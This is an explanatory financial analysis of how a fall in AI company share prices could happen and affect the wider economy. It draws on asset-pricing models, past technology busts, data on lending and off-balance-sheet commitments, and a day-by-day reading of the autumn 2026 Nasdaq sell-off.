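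If prices fall while profits are still rising, trading volume may help to identify the cause. In Scheinkman and Xiong's model, trading should decline as investors stop disagreeing. In the model of Barberis and colleagues, trading should briefly increase when extrapolation reverses, because fundamental traders buy their shares back during the collapse. This wave of trading is larger than the one in which they sold, because extrapolators go from owning a great deal to owning very little.

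The effect on other shares is another clue. When a technology's risk becomes systematic, other companies' shares should fall too, though by less. Pástor and Veronesi found this pattern in the dot-com years, when shares on the older exchanges rose and fell much less than the Nasdaq. A similar comparison for AI would need an index that excludes AI companies.

History offers little guidance on how fast prices would fall. Real share prices fell by 70 per cent between 1901 and 1920, and by 80 per cent in the three years after their 1929 peak, according to an article in *The Economist* quoted by Pástor and Veronesi. Both falls followed technology booms, but the First World War and the Great Depression make it hard to tell how much of either fall was due to technology.

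### Two worked falls

The formula price = next dividend / (r − g) gives a rough idea of how far prices could fall. The next dividend is $1 except in the second row, where it is $1.10 after the change.

| What changes | Price before | Price after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| r rises from 8% to 9%, with g at 5% | $33.33 | $25 | 25% |
| The same, but dividends are also 10% higher | $33.33 | $27.50 | 17.5% |
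| Investors believed g was 5.5% and learn that it is 4%, with r at 8% | $40 | $25 | 37.5% |
| The same, but investors swing to believing 3.5% | $40 | $22.22 | 44% |

The first two rows correspond to the ECB economists' first path. Their second path, on which profits offset the higher premium, would require dividends to be a third higher or their growth rate to rise from 5 to 6 per cent.

The behavioural falls in the last two rows are larger only because of the chosen inputs, and other choices would reverse the ranking. If r rose from 8 to 10 per cent with growth at 5 per cent, the price would fall by 40 per cent. If investors had expected growth of 5.5 per cent when it was actually 5 per cent, the price would fall by 17 per cent.

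An error of 1.5 points is also larger than it sounds, because the formula applies it to every future year. After 20 years, dividends would be about a quarter lower than investors had expected.

If the next dividend stays the same, the size of the fall depends only on the gap between r and g:

**percentage fall = increase in the gap / new gap**

In the first row, the gap widens by 1 point to 4 points, so prices fall by 1/4, or 25 per cent. In the third row, it widens by 1.5 points to 4 points, so prices fall by 37.5 per cent. The fall is the same size whether r has gone up or investors' estimate of g has come down.

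### What shareholders can expect afterwards

In both the first and third rows, the share ends up at $25 with a next dividend of $1, so the dividend alone gives a return of 4 per cent a year. After the rise in the discount rate, dividends and the share price grow by 5 per cent a year, so shareholders earn 9 per cent in total. Once the error is corrected, they grow by 4 per cent, so shareholders earn 8 per cent.

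The higher return compensates existing shareholders slowly. If the discount rate stays at 9 per cent and they reinvest their dividends, they need about 31 years to reach the wealth they would have had if the rate had stayed at 8 per cent. If investors become less worried and the rate returns to 8 per cent, the loss disappears at once.

When a fall in price corrects an error, there is nothing to recover, because the $15 that the share lost was the value of dividends the company was never going to pay. New buyers earn the ordinary 8 per cent, but anyone who paid $40 must wait about 12 years for the price to return to that level. In the first row, the price takes about six years to return to its old level of $33.33.

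The price rebounds only if it first falls too far. If investors come to expect growth of 3.5 per cent, the price falls to $22.22. When they realise this is too pessimistic, it rises by 12.5 per cent to $25. Shareholders still recover less than $3 of the roughly $18 they lost.

The extrapolation model gives little reason to expect prices to fall far below fundamental value. Extrapolators become pessimistic after prices fall, but they cannot sell short, so they can only sell the shares they own. Fundamental traders then own all the shares and want a small discount for the extra risk. With the parameters that Barberis and colleagues chose, the discount is about $2 on a share usually worth between $60 and $100.

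Real AI shares could become more undervalued than the share in the model. Barberis and colleagues note that extrapolators would make that share very undervalued if they could sell short, and short sellers borrowed hundreds of millions of SpaceX shares within weeks of the company's listing. Analysts may also overreact when they cut growth forecasts. The equation that Bordalo and colleagues estimated treats cuts and increases in forecasts the same way, so it implies that growth tends to exceed forecasts after analysts cut them. Forced selling by funds and indebted investors could push prices even lower.

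Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report reminds that hot tech doesn't equate with bubbles* summarises a UBS study in which technology shares returned 14.1 per cent a year over 29 years, compared with 10.0 per cent for the US market. At those rates, $1 would have grown to about $46 in technology and $16 in the market. But the period starts well before the peak of March 2000, so the average does not show what someone who bought at the top earned. The period also ends during the AI boom, so part of the gain could be overpricing.

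### Discount rates and profits in past crashes

Economists have tried to measure how much of past falls came from higher discount rates and how much from lower expected profits. Campbell, Giglio and Polk (2013), in *Hard times*, did this for the US market using quarterly data from 1929 to 2010. They start from an approximation that follows almost directly from the definition of a return:

**unexpected return = news about future dividends − news about future discount rates**

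Nobody can observe either kind of news directly, so Campbell and colleagues estimate how well five variables predict share returns. The variables are the latest market return, the ratio of share prices to ten-year average earnings, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, the gap between the yields of riskier and safer company bonds, and the gap in valuation between cheap and expensive small companies. Discount-rate news is the change in the forecast of future returns when these variables change. Any unexpected return that this news cannot explain counts as news about dividends or other cash flows.

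The S&P 500 fell by 39 per cent between March 2000 and September 2002, and by 44 per cent between September 2007 and March 2009. Campbell and colleagues find that the first fall came mainly from higher discount rates and the second mainly from lower expected profits, with discount rates playing only a minor part until late 2008.

They also classify 12 downturns between 1929 and 2010:

- Three came mainly from bad news about profits, after peaks in 1929, 1937 and 2007. A recession began almost immediately each time.
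- Three came almost entirely from discount rates, after peaks in 1946, 1961 and 1987. No recession followed in the next few years.
- The other six, including the dot-com crash, came mainly from discount rates, but weaker profits added to the fall several quarters later. A recession usually followed after 9 to 18 months.

The result for 2000–2002 is consistent with both the rational and the behavioural explanation. Pástor and Veronesi's 2009 model relies on a higher discount rate, but Campbell and colleagues use "sentiment" almost as another name for discount-rate news. They point out that rational investors may demand a higher return because irrational investors have turned pessimistic and sold shares to them. Someone has to own those shares, and rational investors will take the extra risk only at a lower price.

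Their method can even count the correction of an error as discount-rate news. In the third row of the table of worked falls, investors paid $40 because they expected growth of 5.5 per cent and a return of 8 per cent. True growth was 4 per cent, so a share bought at that price would have returned only 6.5 per cent a year. An economist who forecast returns correctly would see the expected return rise from 6.5 to 8 per cent as the price fell to $25. The whole fall would count as discount-rate news, although investors had required 8 per cent throughout.

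The split therefore shows how much the outlook for returns improved as prices fell, but not whether investors were rational. The outlook improved a great deal in 2000–2002, which partly made up for long-term investors' losses, and much less in 2007–2009.

### Why dot-com profits seem to contradict the split

Gutierrez and Ready found that the profits of highly valued Nasdaq companies fell along with their share prices in the dot-com collapse. The Nasdaq model of 2004 also suggests that bad news about profits contributed heavily to the collapse. Nasdaq companies' return on book value fell from 9 per cent in 1999 to minus 3 per cent in 2000. In the model, investors respond by cutting their estimate of the companies' lasting profit advantage from 3 percentage points a year to 0.9. That alone lowers the market-to-book ratio from 6.9 to 3.4, close to the actual ratio of 3.5 at the end of 2000.

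These findings are compatible with *Hard times* because the two cover different sets of companies. Campbell and colleagues studied the whole market, where smoothed earnings kept rising for three quarters after the peak. Internet shares could have fallen because investors learned that the companies would earn much less than they had hoped, and other shares mainly because investors demanded a higher return. The Nasdaq model is consistent with this, since the premium it implies for shares on the older exchanges rose from 1.8 per cent at the end of 1999 to 3.2 per cent at the end of 2002.

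The split also depends on the accuracy of the return forecasts behind it. Campbell and colleagues use one version estimated from the data without theoretical restrictions and another that requires the forecasts to fit a theory of how investors price risk. The second version fails a statistical test, although it predicted returns better in later data. The first version attributes the late 2008 fall mostly to discount rates, and the second attributes it mostly to profits. Both versions give similar results for 2000–2002, and those results also held under most changes to the choice of variables.

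Technology companies would differ much less from the market today. AI companies make up about half of the S&P 500, so a collapse in their expected profits would also lower the expected profits of the whole index. The resulting fall in prices could be as large as the one in 2000–2002 but leave index investors less likely to recover their losses.

### How deep a rational fall could be

Suppose a share costs $40 because investors correctly expect growth of 5.5 per cent and require a return of 8 per cent. If the required return rises to 9.5 per cent, the price falls to $25, the same as if investors had learned that growth would be only 4 per cent. An expensive share can therefore fall this far whether the growth forecast is right or wrong.

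The published models give no reason to expect milder falls under the rational explanation than under the behavioural one. In the main version of the 2009 model, the remaining uncertainty is large enough to make a share worth about 80 per cent less with adoption than without it. In the main example of the extrapolation model, the price is 30 per cent above fundamental value and falls by only 20 per cent. Overpricing alone could explain a fall of three-quarters, like the Nasdaq's after March 2000, only if the peak price were four times fundamental value. Overpricing on that scale is possible, but it is far greater than in the resale examples or the main extrapolation example.

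Gutierrez and Ready argue that wider adoption raises discount rates too gradually to cause a collapse, which makes one rational explanation for a deep fall in prices less plausible. But the risk premium could rise for other reasons, such as a recession or investors becoming less willing to take risks. It was unusually low in 2026, so it had much more room to rise than to fall.

A severe fall would probably have more than one cause. If investors lowered their growth estimate for the $40 share from 5.5 to 4 per cent and raised their required return from 8 to 9 per cent, the price would halve to $20. The higher required return would come partly from rational caution, and the lower growth estimate might correct an error or respond to bad luck.

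The price of a share with a lower price-to-earnings ratio, such as Nvidia's, is less sensitive to small changes in r and g, but it would still halve if earnings halved and the ratio stayed the same.

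## What a fall would do to the wider economy

The damage from a fall in AI share prices would depend more on who has borrowed, who owns the shares and how far policymakers can respond than on whether investors had been rational. A pension fund that loses $10 billion has to make up the same amount whether prices fell because investors demanded a higher risk premium or because they corrected their forecasts. The cause matters more in the longer run, because AI would keep raising incomes after share prices dropped only if the technology works.

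### What made past busts harmful

The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* (2025) compared ten past bubbles, meaning booms that ended in a collapse. Four things mattered most for the economic damage: what set off the boom, how large and durable the investment was, whether the assets proved useful, and who bore the losses. The list does not include whether prices had been reasonable.

The table shows six of the booms the article discusses. The detail about American railway debt comes from EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025).

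| Boom | What made the bust better or worse | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Investment rose from 5% to 13% of GDP in three years, then halved | Unemployment doubled |
| British railways, 1860s | Banks bore the losses and cut their lending | A deeper downturn |
| US railways, 1870s | Railway companies had borrowed heavily | The longest slump in US history |
| US electronics, 1960s | Many investors each lost a little | Almost no effect on the economy |
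| Japanese shares and property, 1980s | Tax policy, low interest rates and deregulation set off the boom | Decades of slow growth |
| Dot-com | Many investors each lost a little | No long slump |

The American railways failed when they had more bonds to sell than investors wanted to buy. Their failure caused one of New York's biggest banks to fail too, and the panic of 1873 followed.

An AI bust would rank behind only the three great railway busts of the 19th century in severity, according to scoring that The Economist calls rough. The scoring covers only ten cases, too few to show which factor matters most. It also reflects conditions in 2025, when the big technology companies had little debt and American banks financed little of the AI boom directly. Borrowing has since grown fast, and banks are more exposed.

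The damage to the wider economy also depends on how the boom ends, and EconoFact describes three possibilities. If the technology falls short, investment collapses and companies that built too much get into trouble. If AI works but its developers cannot charge enough for it, the AI industry shrinks while the companies that use AI prosper. If the industry does well overall, a few developers may still win at the expense of the rest. EconoFact associates a serious recession only with the first ending. Both over-optimistic investors and rational but unlucky ones could face any of the three.

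### How an overpriced boom can leave an economy richer

Overpriced shares may do the economy some lasting good. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models a boom in which investors pay too much and prices then fall, but the economy still ends up permanently richer. Whether this happens depends on how much companies have built before prices fall.

The model has two groups of people. Workers spend all their wages. Capital owners save, and the richer they are, the lower the return they accept in the long run:

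**required return = ρ / (1 + θW)**

W is the owners' wealth, ρ (rho) measures their impatience, and θ (theta) measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. With Caballero's illustrative values of 7 per cent for ρ and 1 for θ, owners require a return of 3.0 per cent a year when W is 1.3 and 2.6 per cent when it is 1.7.

Companies can use capital as ordinary equipment or as AI that does workers' tasks. Each extra machine normally earns less than the one before, because there are only so many workers to use it. AI prevents this decline for a while by doing the work of additional workers. It also shifts income from workers to capital owners, who save more as they get richer. The return on capital then holds steady while the return that owners require keeps falling, so the economy can sustain a much larger amount of capital.

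Caballero's formulas and illustrative values give three possible resting points for the economy. The middle one is unstable and marks the threshold between the other two.

| | Low-capital state | Threshold | High-capital state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (low state = 100) | 100 | 111 | 131 |
| Interest rate | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Wage (low state = 100) | 100 | 101 | 103 |
| Workers' share of output | 67% | 65% | 62% |

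Rational investors who start in the low state stay there. A high price for capital today would have to be supported by profits and price gains at every later date, and that doesn't happen on any path from the low state.

Temporary optimism can carry the economy across the threshold. Investors come to believe that capital earns an extra return, so they pay more for it, and companies respond by building more:

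**growth of capital = ψ × log(q) − δ**

Here q is the price of installed capital divided by the cost of replacing it, δ is the rate at which capital wears out (5 per cent a year), and ψ is how strongly companies respond (0.4). Capital stays constant when q is about 1.13. If optimism keeps q 10 per cent above that level, capital grows by 3.8 per cent a year and reaches the threshold in just under three years. If q is only 5 per cent above that level, capital takes about five and a half years to reach the threshold.

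Optimism fades in the meantime, because the extra return never arrives:

**optimism after t years = starting optimism / (1 + h × t)**

A larger h means investors learn faster. Suppose one group starts by expecting an extra 6 points a year and learns quickly, with an h of 1. After five years it expects only 1 extra point. A second group starts at 3 points but learns slowly, with an h of 0.1, and still expects 2 points after five years. Caballero concludes that modest optimism that lasts can sustain a boom when stronger optimism that fades quickly cannot. The optimism needed to keep the boom going also shrinks as capital accumulates, so the boom's survival depends on how fast that happens relative to how fast investors learn.

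If investors lose faith before the economy reaches the threshold, the price of capital, q, drops suddenly. Companies then replace only some of the capital that wears out, and the economy drifts back to the low state. If investors lose faith after the threshold, the price can decline gradually while capital keeps growing towards the high state. The price falls in both cases because q is the same at every resting point.

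The owners of capital consume less while they finance the boom, and they earn less than they expected. If they were extremely optimistic, they end up worse off even when the economy reaches the high state. Workers never earn less than they did at the start.

That last result depends heavily on the model leaving out unemployment, banks and bankruptcies, which did much of the harm in past busts. Caballero describes the model as deliberately simple, with one sector, one representative capital owner and one process for forming beliefs, and says his figures illustrate the mechanism rather than measure it. The high state exists only for some parameter values, and the claim that rational investors cannot reach it relies on a condition that he checks numerically for his example but does not prove in general.

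The model does fit one feature of 2026, high interest rates while companies are building. The Bank of England thinks AI investment may be adding to upward pressure on real interest rates worldwide, but energy prices and worries about public debt were also pushing up bond yields.

### What AI investment would leave behind

A data centre's usefulness after a bust does not depend on why its owner built it. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres that will be worth $180 billion if demand for AI is strong and $40 billion if it is weak. If both outcomes are equally likely, the data centres are worth $110 billion on average, and building them is a reasonable bet. If the true chance of strong demand is only 30 per cent, they are worth $82 billion on average, and over-optimism has led the company into an expected loss of $18 billion. But if demand turns out weak, the company owns data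 centres worth $40 billion whichever probability was correct.

On average, projects lose money if investors are over-optimistic and make money if investors are rational, although some still fail badly in the rational case. In Pástor and Veronesi's 2009 model, share prices fall because the whole economy is adopting the technology, so the equipment is most useful when shareholders are losing money.

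What a bust leaves behind also depends on how long the assets last. The lines built during Britain's railway mania became the backbone of England's rail network, and the surplus fibre-optic cable that American companies laid in the 1990s later carried streaming and video calls. But The Economist says much of the equipment that Japanese electronics companies bought in the 1980s never served a useful purpose. It estimates that the average American technology company's assets last nine years, compared with 15 years for telecoms assets in the 1990s.

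The table shows how much of a new asset's value remains if that value falls by an equal amount each year. The five-year life is an assumption that applies only to chips.

| Useful life | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 years | 67% | 44% | 0% |
| 15 years | 80% | 67% | 33% |

Fibre could be left unused in the ground until customers needed it. AI chips lose their usefulness much sooner, though the buildings and power connections around them can last nearly as long as fibre. If demand arrives five years late, much of the equipment will need replacing by then.

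Short equipment lives also weaken Caballero's argument. With his illustrative values, raising the annual depreciation rate from 5 to 6 per cent eliminates the high-capital state, because owners would have to spend too much on replacements. A technology about 15 per cent more productive would restore it. Caballero does not report this calculation, but it follows from his formulas and shows that his example works only within a narrow range of values.

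A glut at least ends sooner when capacity wears out quickly. If companies have built 30 per cent too much and then stop buying, the surplus disappears in about two years with a nine-year lifespan and about three and a half years with a 15-year one.

### Less building and less spending

The first direct effect of a bust would be less construction. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, taking the midpoint of their plans, which is a little over 2 per cent of US GDP. If that spending halved, as British railway investment did, demand would fall by just over 1 per cent of GDP, compared with about 6.5 per cent in the British case. Some of the American loss would fall on other countries, because much of the equipment is imported.

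Households would cut back too. Shares made up about 30 per cent of American households' net worth in 2025, compared with 26 per cent in early 2000. AI companies make up half of the S&P 500. If they also make up half of a typical household's shares, and they fall by half while other shares hold steady, the household's net worth drops by 7.5 per cent.

Oxford Economics, a consultancy cited by The Economist, estimates that US consumer spending changes by about 14 cents for every dollar of financial wealth gained or lost. Goldman Sachs put the gain in AI companies' value since late 2022 at about $27 trillion. If a third of that gain vanished and American households owned half of the shares, directly or through funds, they would lose $4.5 trillion and cut their spending by $630 billion, or about 2 per cent of US GDP.

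This estimate depends heavily on the 14-cent figure. Rich households own most of the shares, and they can often keep spending after a loss. If they cut spending by only 5 cents per dollar lost, the total would be $225 billion.

The cause of the fall should also affect how households respond. When a share drops from $33 to $25 because the discount rate has risen, a household living on its dividends can spend as much as before. When it drops from $40 to $25 because growth will be slower, the household will receive less in later years than it had planned. Campbell and colleagues' history of US downturns fits this pattern, since recessions came soonest after falls caused mainly by bad news about profits. But recessions also reduce profits, so the causation probably runs partly in the other direction.

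### Funds that have to sell

Euro area households have about €440 billion of exposure to US technology shares, much of it through low-cost funds that track global indices. Andersson and colleagues note that these households may not realise how concentrated their investments are. A 40 per cent fall in these shares would cost them €176 billion. If they cut spending by 14 cents for each euro lost, as American households do for each dollar, they would spend about €25 billion less, a small amount in an economy of more than €15 trillion.

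The larger danger is that the funds spread the fall to other assets. When investors ask for their money back, a fund sells whatever it can sell easily. If withdrawals continue, it may have to accept very low prices for the rest, which worries the remaining investors and leads to more withdrawals. European share prices have also tended to move closely with American ones, so European shareholders could lose money even if they own no AI shares.

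Technology funds seem especially prone to withdrawals. Baudino, Bosio and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of investor behaviour in highly valued equity markets*, used weekly data from 2007 to May 2026 to estimate how investors in euro area funds respond to shocks. Flows into and out of US technology funds responded more strongly than flows for other share funds to changes in interest rates, economic news and appetite for risk. They could not tell whether high valuations or swings in the technology business explain the stronger response.

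They also warn that funds hold little cash. Suppose a fund has €98 in shares and €2 in cash. Its shares fall by 20 per cent, and investors then withdraw 5 per cent of what is left, about €4. The cash covers half of that, and the fund has to sell shares to raise the rest.

Funds that borrow may have to sell even if nobody withdraws money. Suppose a hedge fund owns $150 of shares, bought with $100 of its own money and $50 of borrowed money. A 20 per cent fall reduces the shares to $120 and the fund's own money to $70. To get back to $1.50 of shares for each dollar of its own, the fund must sell $15 of shares while prices are falling.

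According to 樊, the Federal Reserve reported in November 2026 that hedge funds' borrowing was at its highest since the Fed's data began in 2013, and that a few funds accounted for much of it. So far the effects have stayed mostly within the stock market, and the Bank of England found that only limited stress had spread to other markets that autumn. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's warning that, in a more severe shock, investors who lose money on shares could also reduce their borrowing in other markets, including those for government bonds.

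### Who has lent to the builders

Losses do more harm when lenders bear them. Suppose a $100 million data centre falls in value to $60 million. If its owners paid for it with their own money, they lose $40 million, and the loss may spread no further. If they borrowed $80 million, they lose their own $20 million and the lenders lose another $20 million. A bank that keeps $10 of its own money for every $100 of loans must raise new money or cut its lending by about $10 for each dollar it has lost.

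AI companies have quickly turned to borrowing. Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing between January and October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Federal Reserve figures that 樊 reports. This debt made up about 31 per cent of bonds issued by financially strong companies outside the financial sector, up from less than 6 per cent in 2023.

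The Bank of England's figure is much smaller because it covers only AI-related bonds issued by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud-computing networks. The Bank expects them to issue more than $305 billion of these bonds in 2026, or about 8 per cent of all bonds from financially strong companies.

The largest US banks now have close to $1 trillion of exposure to companies involved in financing advanced computing, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). That total includes lending to electricity companies and the big technology companies, which could repay most of their loans even if their AI projects failed, so it is not a forecast of losses.

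Euro area banks have little direct exposure to a fall in AI assets, according to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), but close links with funds and other lenders that are exposed. Some of those lenders are already under strain. 樊 reports that funds lending privately to American companies were still limiting withdrawals in November.

The extra borrowing has had little effect on the wider bond market so far. In a letter to two members of the European Parliament, Lagarde (2026), the president of the ECB, reported only small and temporary effects on similar companies' borrowing and no significant effect on government bond yields. She added that AI companies' borrowing was still at an early stage and would probably grow substantially.

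### Promises that do not yet count as debt

Technology companies have also promised large payments that do not appear among their debts. A hyperscaler might sign a long lease on a data centre that someone else will build, and the builder borrows against the promised rent. Under US accounting rules, the hyperscaler does not record the lease as a liability until it starts using the building.

Meta found another way to keep the full debt for its $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana off its balance sheet, using a joint venture in which the investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80 per cent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*).

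Three central banks have added up such promises, but their totals overlap and cannot be combined. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the Federal Reserve's figure, and *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the details of the Bank of England's.

| Central bank | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
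| Federal Reserve | Leases that have not started, contracts to pay whether or not the company uses the service, and guarantees of equipment's resale value, at seven companies | Over $3 trillion |
| ECB | Commitments off the balance sheet at eight companies, including Nvidia, Oracle and Anthropic | Over $4 trillion |
| Bank of England | Hyperscalers' existing debt as well as leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans | Slightly over $4 trillion |

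Guarantees of resale value are particularly risky because they cost most when the AI industry is doing badly. Suppose a chip designer promises a lender that chips will be worth at least $40 million in three years. If demand is strong, the designer owes nothing, but if a glut reduces the chips' value to $15 million, it owes $25 million just as its own sales are falling.

Long commitments can soften a bust at first, because data-centre owners keep receiving rent and can repay their lenders. That works only as long as the technology companies can pay, so the cause of the fall matters. The companies' profits would still be coming in if share prices fell because of a higher risk premium, but disappointing profits would leave them with less money to pay the same bills, however reasonable the original forecasts had been.

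Forecasts may be hard to judge because some AI companies finance their own customers. If a chip designer invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends the money on the designer's chips, the designer reports $10 billion of sales without any outside demand. It loses those sales when the financing stops.

### What the official scenarios assume

The official warnings of 2026 mostly start from disappointment about AI's profits or productivity.

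| Source | What goes wrong | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, January | Investors lower their expectations of productivity gains from AI | Investment declines, and an abrupt fall in prices spreads beyond AI companies and reduces household wealth |
| IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), April | Expected profits fall, perhaps because competition reduces profit margins | Investment declines and prices fall abruptly, even if the productivity gains arrive |
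| Bank of England, November | Markets come under stress, or investors expect less revenue from AI | Companies struggle with their financing commitments |
| ECB review, November | AI companies' earnings disappoint | Debt for the building gradually moves onto their balance sheets, and their credit ratings worsen |

None of these scenarios depends on whether the earlier expectations were reasonable. They also differ from the 2009 model, in which share prices fall while profits are still rising. The IMF's April scenario is closest to that model, since the technology succeeds but shareholders lose because competition passes the gains to customers. That scenario should do the least harm to the wider economy, as long as lenders survive it.

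Respondents to the Federal Reserve's autumn survey on financial stability mentioned AI more often than any other risk, according to 樊. But they expected cyberattacks and unsustainable public debt to have the most serious consequences.

### How much room policymakers have

After the dot-com boom, the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 6.5 per cent at the end of 2000 to 1 per cent by mid-2003. Andersson and colleagues warn that policymakers now have much less room to cut rates or to support the economy through taxes and public spending.

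Inflation is the main obstacle to rate cuts. When the ECB published its review in November 2026, higher energy prices had pushed inflation up, central banks were raising rates, and investors expected further increases. A bust would lower inflation by reducing spending, so central banks might have more room to cut rates than they seemed to have. They would have less room if energy prices kept rising during the slump.

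Governments are also less able to help. The Bank of England points out that public debt is rising relative to GDP around the world and government bond yields in several advanced economies are close to their highest in two decades. An end to the AI building boom might lower those yields by reducing demand for borrowed money. But if hedge funds sold government bonds to cover their losses on shares, yields could jump just when governments needed to borrow more.

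Lower interest rates would also do more to offset a fall caused by a higher risk premium than one caused by lower expected profits. If the risk premium rises by one percentage point and the riskless rate falls by the same amount, the discount rate and share prices stay the same. If AI companies are going to earn less than investors expected, lower rates can support share prices and help borrowers, but they cannot replace the missing profits or create a use for surplus data centres.

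## The sell-off of autumn 2026 read by each explanation

The Nasdaq Composite fell 18 per cent between its record on 6 October 2026 and 20 November, then regained just under a third of the loss by 4 December. Much of the bad news was about how fast companies could keep building data centres and whether the spending would be profitable. That fits a fall in expected growth better than Pástor and Veronesi's 2009 model, in which prices fall because large-scale adoption gets closer. The news doesn't establish whether investors' earlier expectations had been reasonable.

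### From the record to 4 December

| Close | Nasdaq | Below record | S&P 500 | Below record | Ten-year Treasury yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 27,600 | – | 7,819 | – | About 5.3% |
| 5 November | 24,315 | 11.9% | 7,354 | 5.9% | 4.84% |
| 20 November | 22,618 | 18.1% | 6,910 | 11.6% | 4.93% |
| 1 December | 24,800 | 10.1% | 7,404 | 5.3% | 5.06% |
| 4 December | 24,187 | 12.4% | 7,297 | 6.7% | 5.02% |

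The boom was narrow at its peak. On 6 October the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which has less exposure to technology, was still about 5 per cent below its August high, according to The Straits Times. The Nasdaq then fell almost 7 per cent over four weeks.

The first big drop came on 5 November, two days after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. The Nasdaq fell 5.5 per cent and the S&P 500 fell 4.4 per cent, its worst day since April 2025. Nvidia lost 9.3 per cent and its rival AMD 17.3 per cent, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*.

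Prices partly recovered. On 13 November the Nasdaq was 3 per cent above its 5 November level, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026). But Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the day before, and the S&P 500 was two days into a run of seven daily losses.

That run ended on 20 November, when the S&P 500 fell 3.7 per cent. This took it more than 10 per cent below its high, a drop that market reports call a correction. The Nasdaq fell 5.3 per cent and lost its gains for the year. NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026) reports that Nvidia fell 13.8 per cent that day and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell 10.7 per cent.

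Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, according to Orton's *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026). The Nasdaq gained almost 10 per cent over the six trading days to 1 December, reaching the level reported in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

AI shares fell again on 4 December after a report that OpenAI was missing its revenue target. Nvidia lost 7.8 per cent and the Nasdaq 2.4 per cent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), written an hour before the close, gives almost the same figures.

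### Sorting the reported causes

Most of the reported causes are news about cash flows or the discount rate. A change of mood is the remaining explanation when a price moves without either kind of news. The table sorts the causes that news reports gave most often, including those in the Associated Press article *A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving* (2026).

| Reported cause | Main type | Complication |
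|---|---|---|
| Midterm results and limits on data centres | Cash flow | The Dow rose 3% the day after the vote |
| Higher interest rates | Discount rate | Ten-year yields were lower on the worst days than at the peak |
| Spending funded by debt | Cash flow and discount rate | Investors had known about the borrowing for months |
| Change of leadership at Nvidia | Cash flow, mainly at one company | Rival chip designers fell about as far |
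| Reception of Anthropic's listing | Mood | The price may have reflected news about the whole sector |
| OpenAI's revenue | Cash flow | The target was internal |

Voters in Texas and Georgia elected governors who had promised to stop new data-centre construction. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put about 30 per cent of the US capacity due in 2028 at risk, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

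Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology shares, also lowered his forecasts. He now expected growth in the industry's capital spending to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. He thought at least 10 per cent of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States would never open, as Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*.

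News on this scale could justify much of the fall on 5 November. Nvidia's shares fell 9.3 per cent that day, and they would be worth 10 per cent less if its profits were 10 per cent lower in every future year. Its loss could be smaller, because it also sells chips abroad, where some of the cancelled construction might move, or larger if the limits slowed growth for many years.

The timing is harder to explain rationally. Investors knew the election result on Wednesday 4 November, but the broad market rose that day and fell on Thursday. The companies most affected fell sooner. CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to build data centres, fell 9 per cent on Thursday and 18 per cent over the two days, so it must have lost about 10 per cent on Wednesday. Some information also came out later. Meta's president said on Wednesday that building in the United States was "going to be harder", and Ives published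 his forecasts on Thursday.

Huang left and returned within 11 days, which allows a rough test of whether his departure caused the sell-off. If it did, his return should have reversed the fall. Technology shares did start to recover the day he returned, but Nvidia was falling again on 4 December, after senators had questioned Huang about advanced chips that ended up in China. Trouble at Nvidia should also have helped its competitors, yet AMD fell 13.3 per cent on 20 November, evidently because investors were worried about demand for chips in general.

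The swings in Anthropic's share price come closest to being caused by mood alone. Investors paid $83 a share in the offering and as much as $115.10 on the first day of trading, 19 November. The price was $88.30 a day later and briefly fell below $83 the following week, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) reports that it rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November. Anthropic's prospects are unlikely to have changed that much in seven trading days, though a young company's value is very sensitive to small changes in expected growth. The first release of insiders' shares was not due until 15 December, so it cannot have added to the supply.

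### Interest rates and the risk premium

Higher interest rates are a weak explanation for the overall fall. The ten-year Treasury yield was about 5.3 per cent when share prices peaked and 4.93 per cent at their low on 20 November. The yield also fell on each of the three worst days for AI shares, 5 and 20 November and 4 December, as investors moved into government bonds.

If the discount rate did rise, the cause must therefore have been a higher risk premium. Suppose a share has a discount rate of 8 per cent and expected growth of 5 per cent, a gap of 3 points. For its price to fall by 18 per cent, as the Nasdaq did, the gap has to widen to about 3.7 points. Since the riskless yield fell by about 0.35 points, the premium would have had to rise by about 1 point. A fall of about 1 point in expected growth, from 5 to 4 per cent, would have had the same effect. (If bond yields fell only because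 investors expected less inflation, growth in dollars would slow too, and a change of about 0.7 points in either figure would be enough.)

Either change is plausible. The Federal Reserve had estimated that the premium was unusually low, so it could have risen by 1 point. But a fall in bond yields does not show which change occurred, because investors buy government bonds both when they become more cautious and when they expect slower growth.

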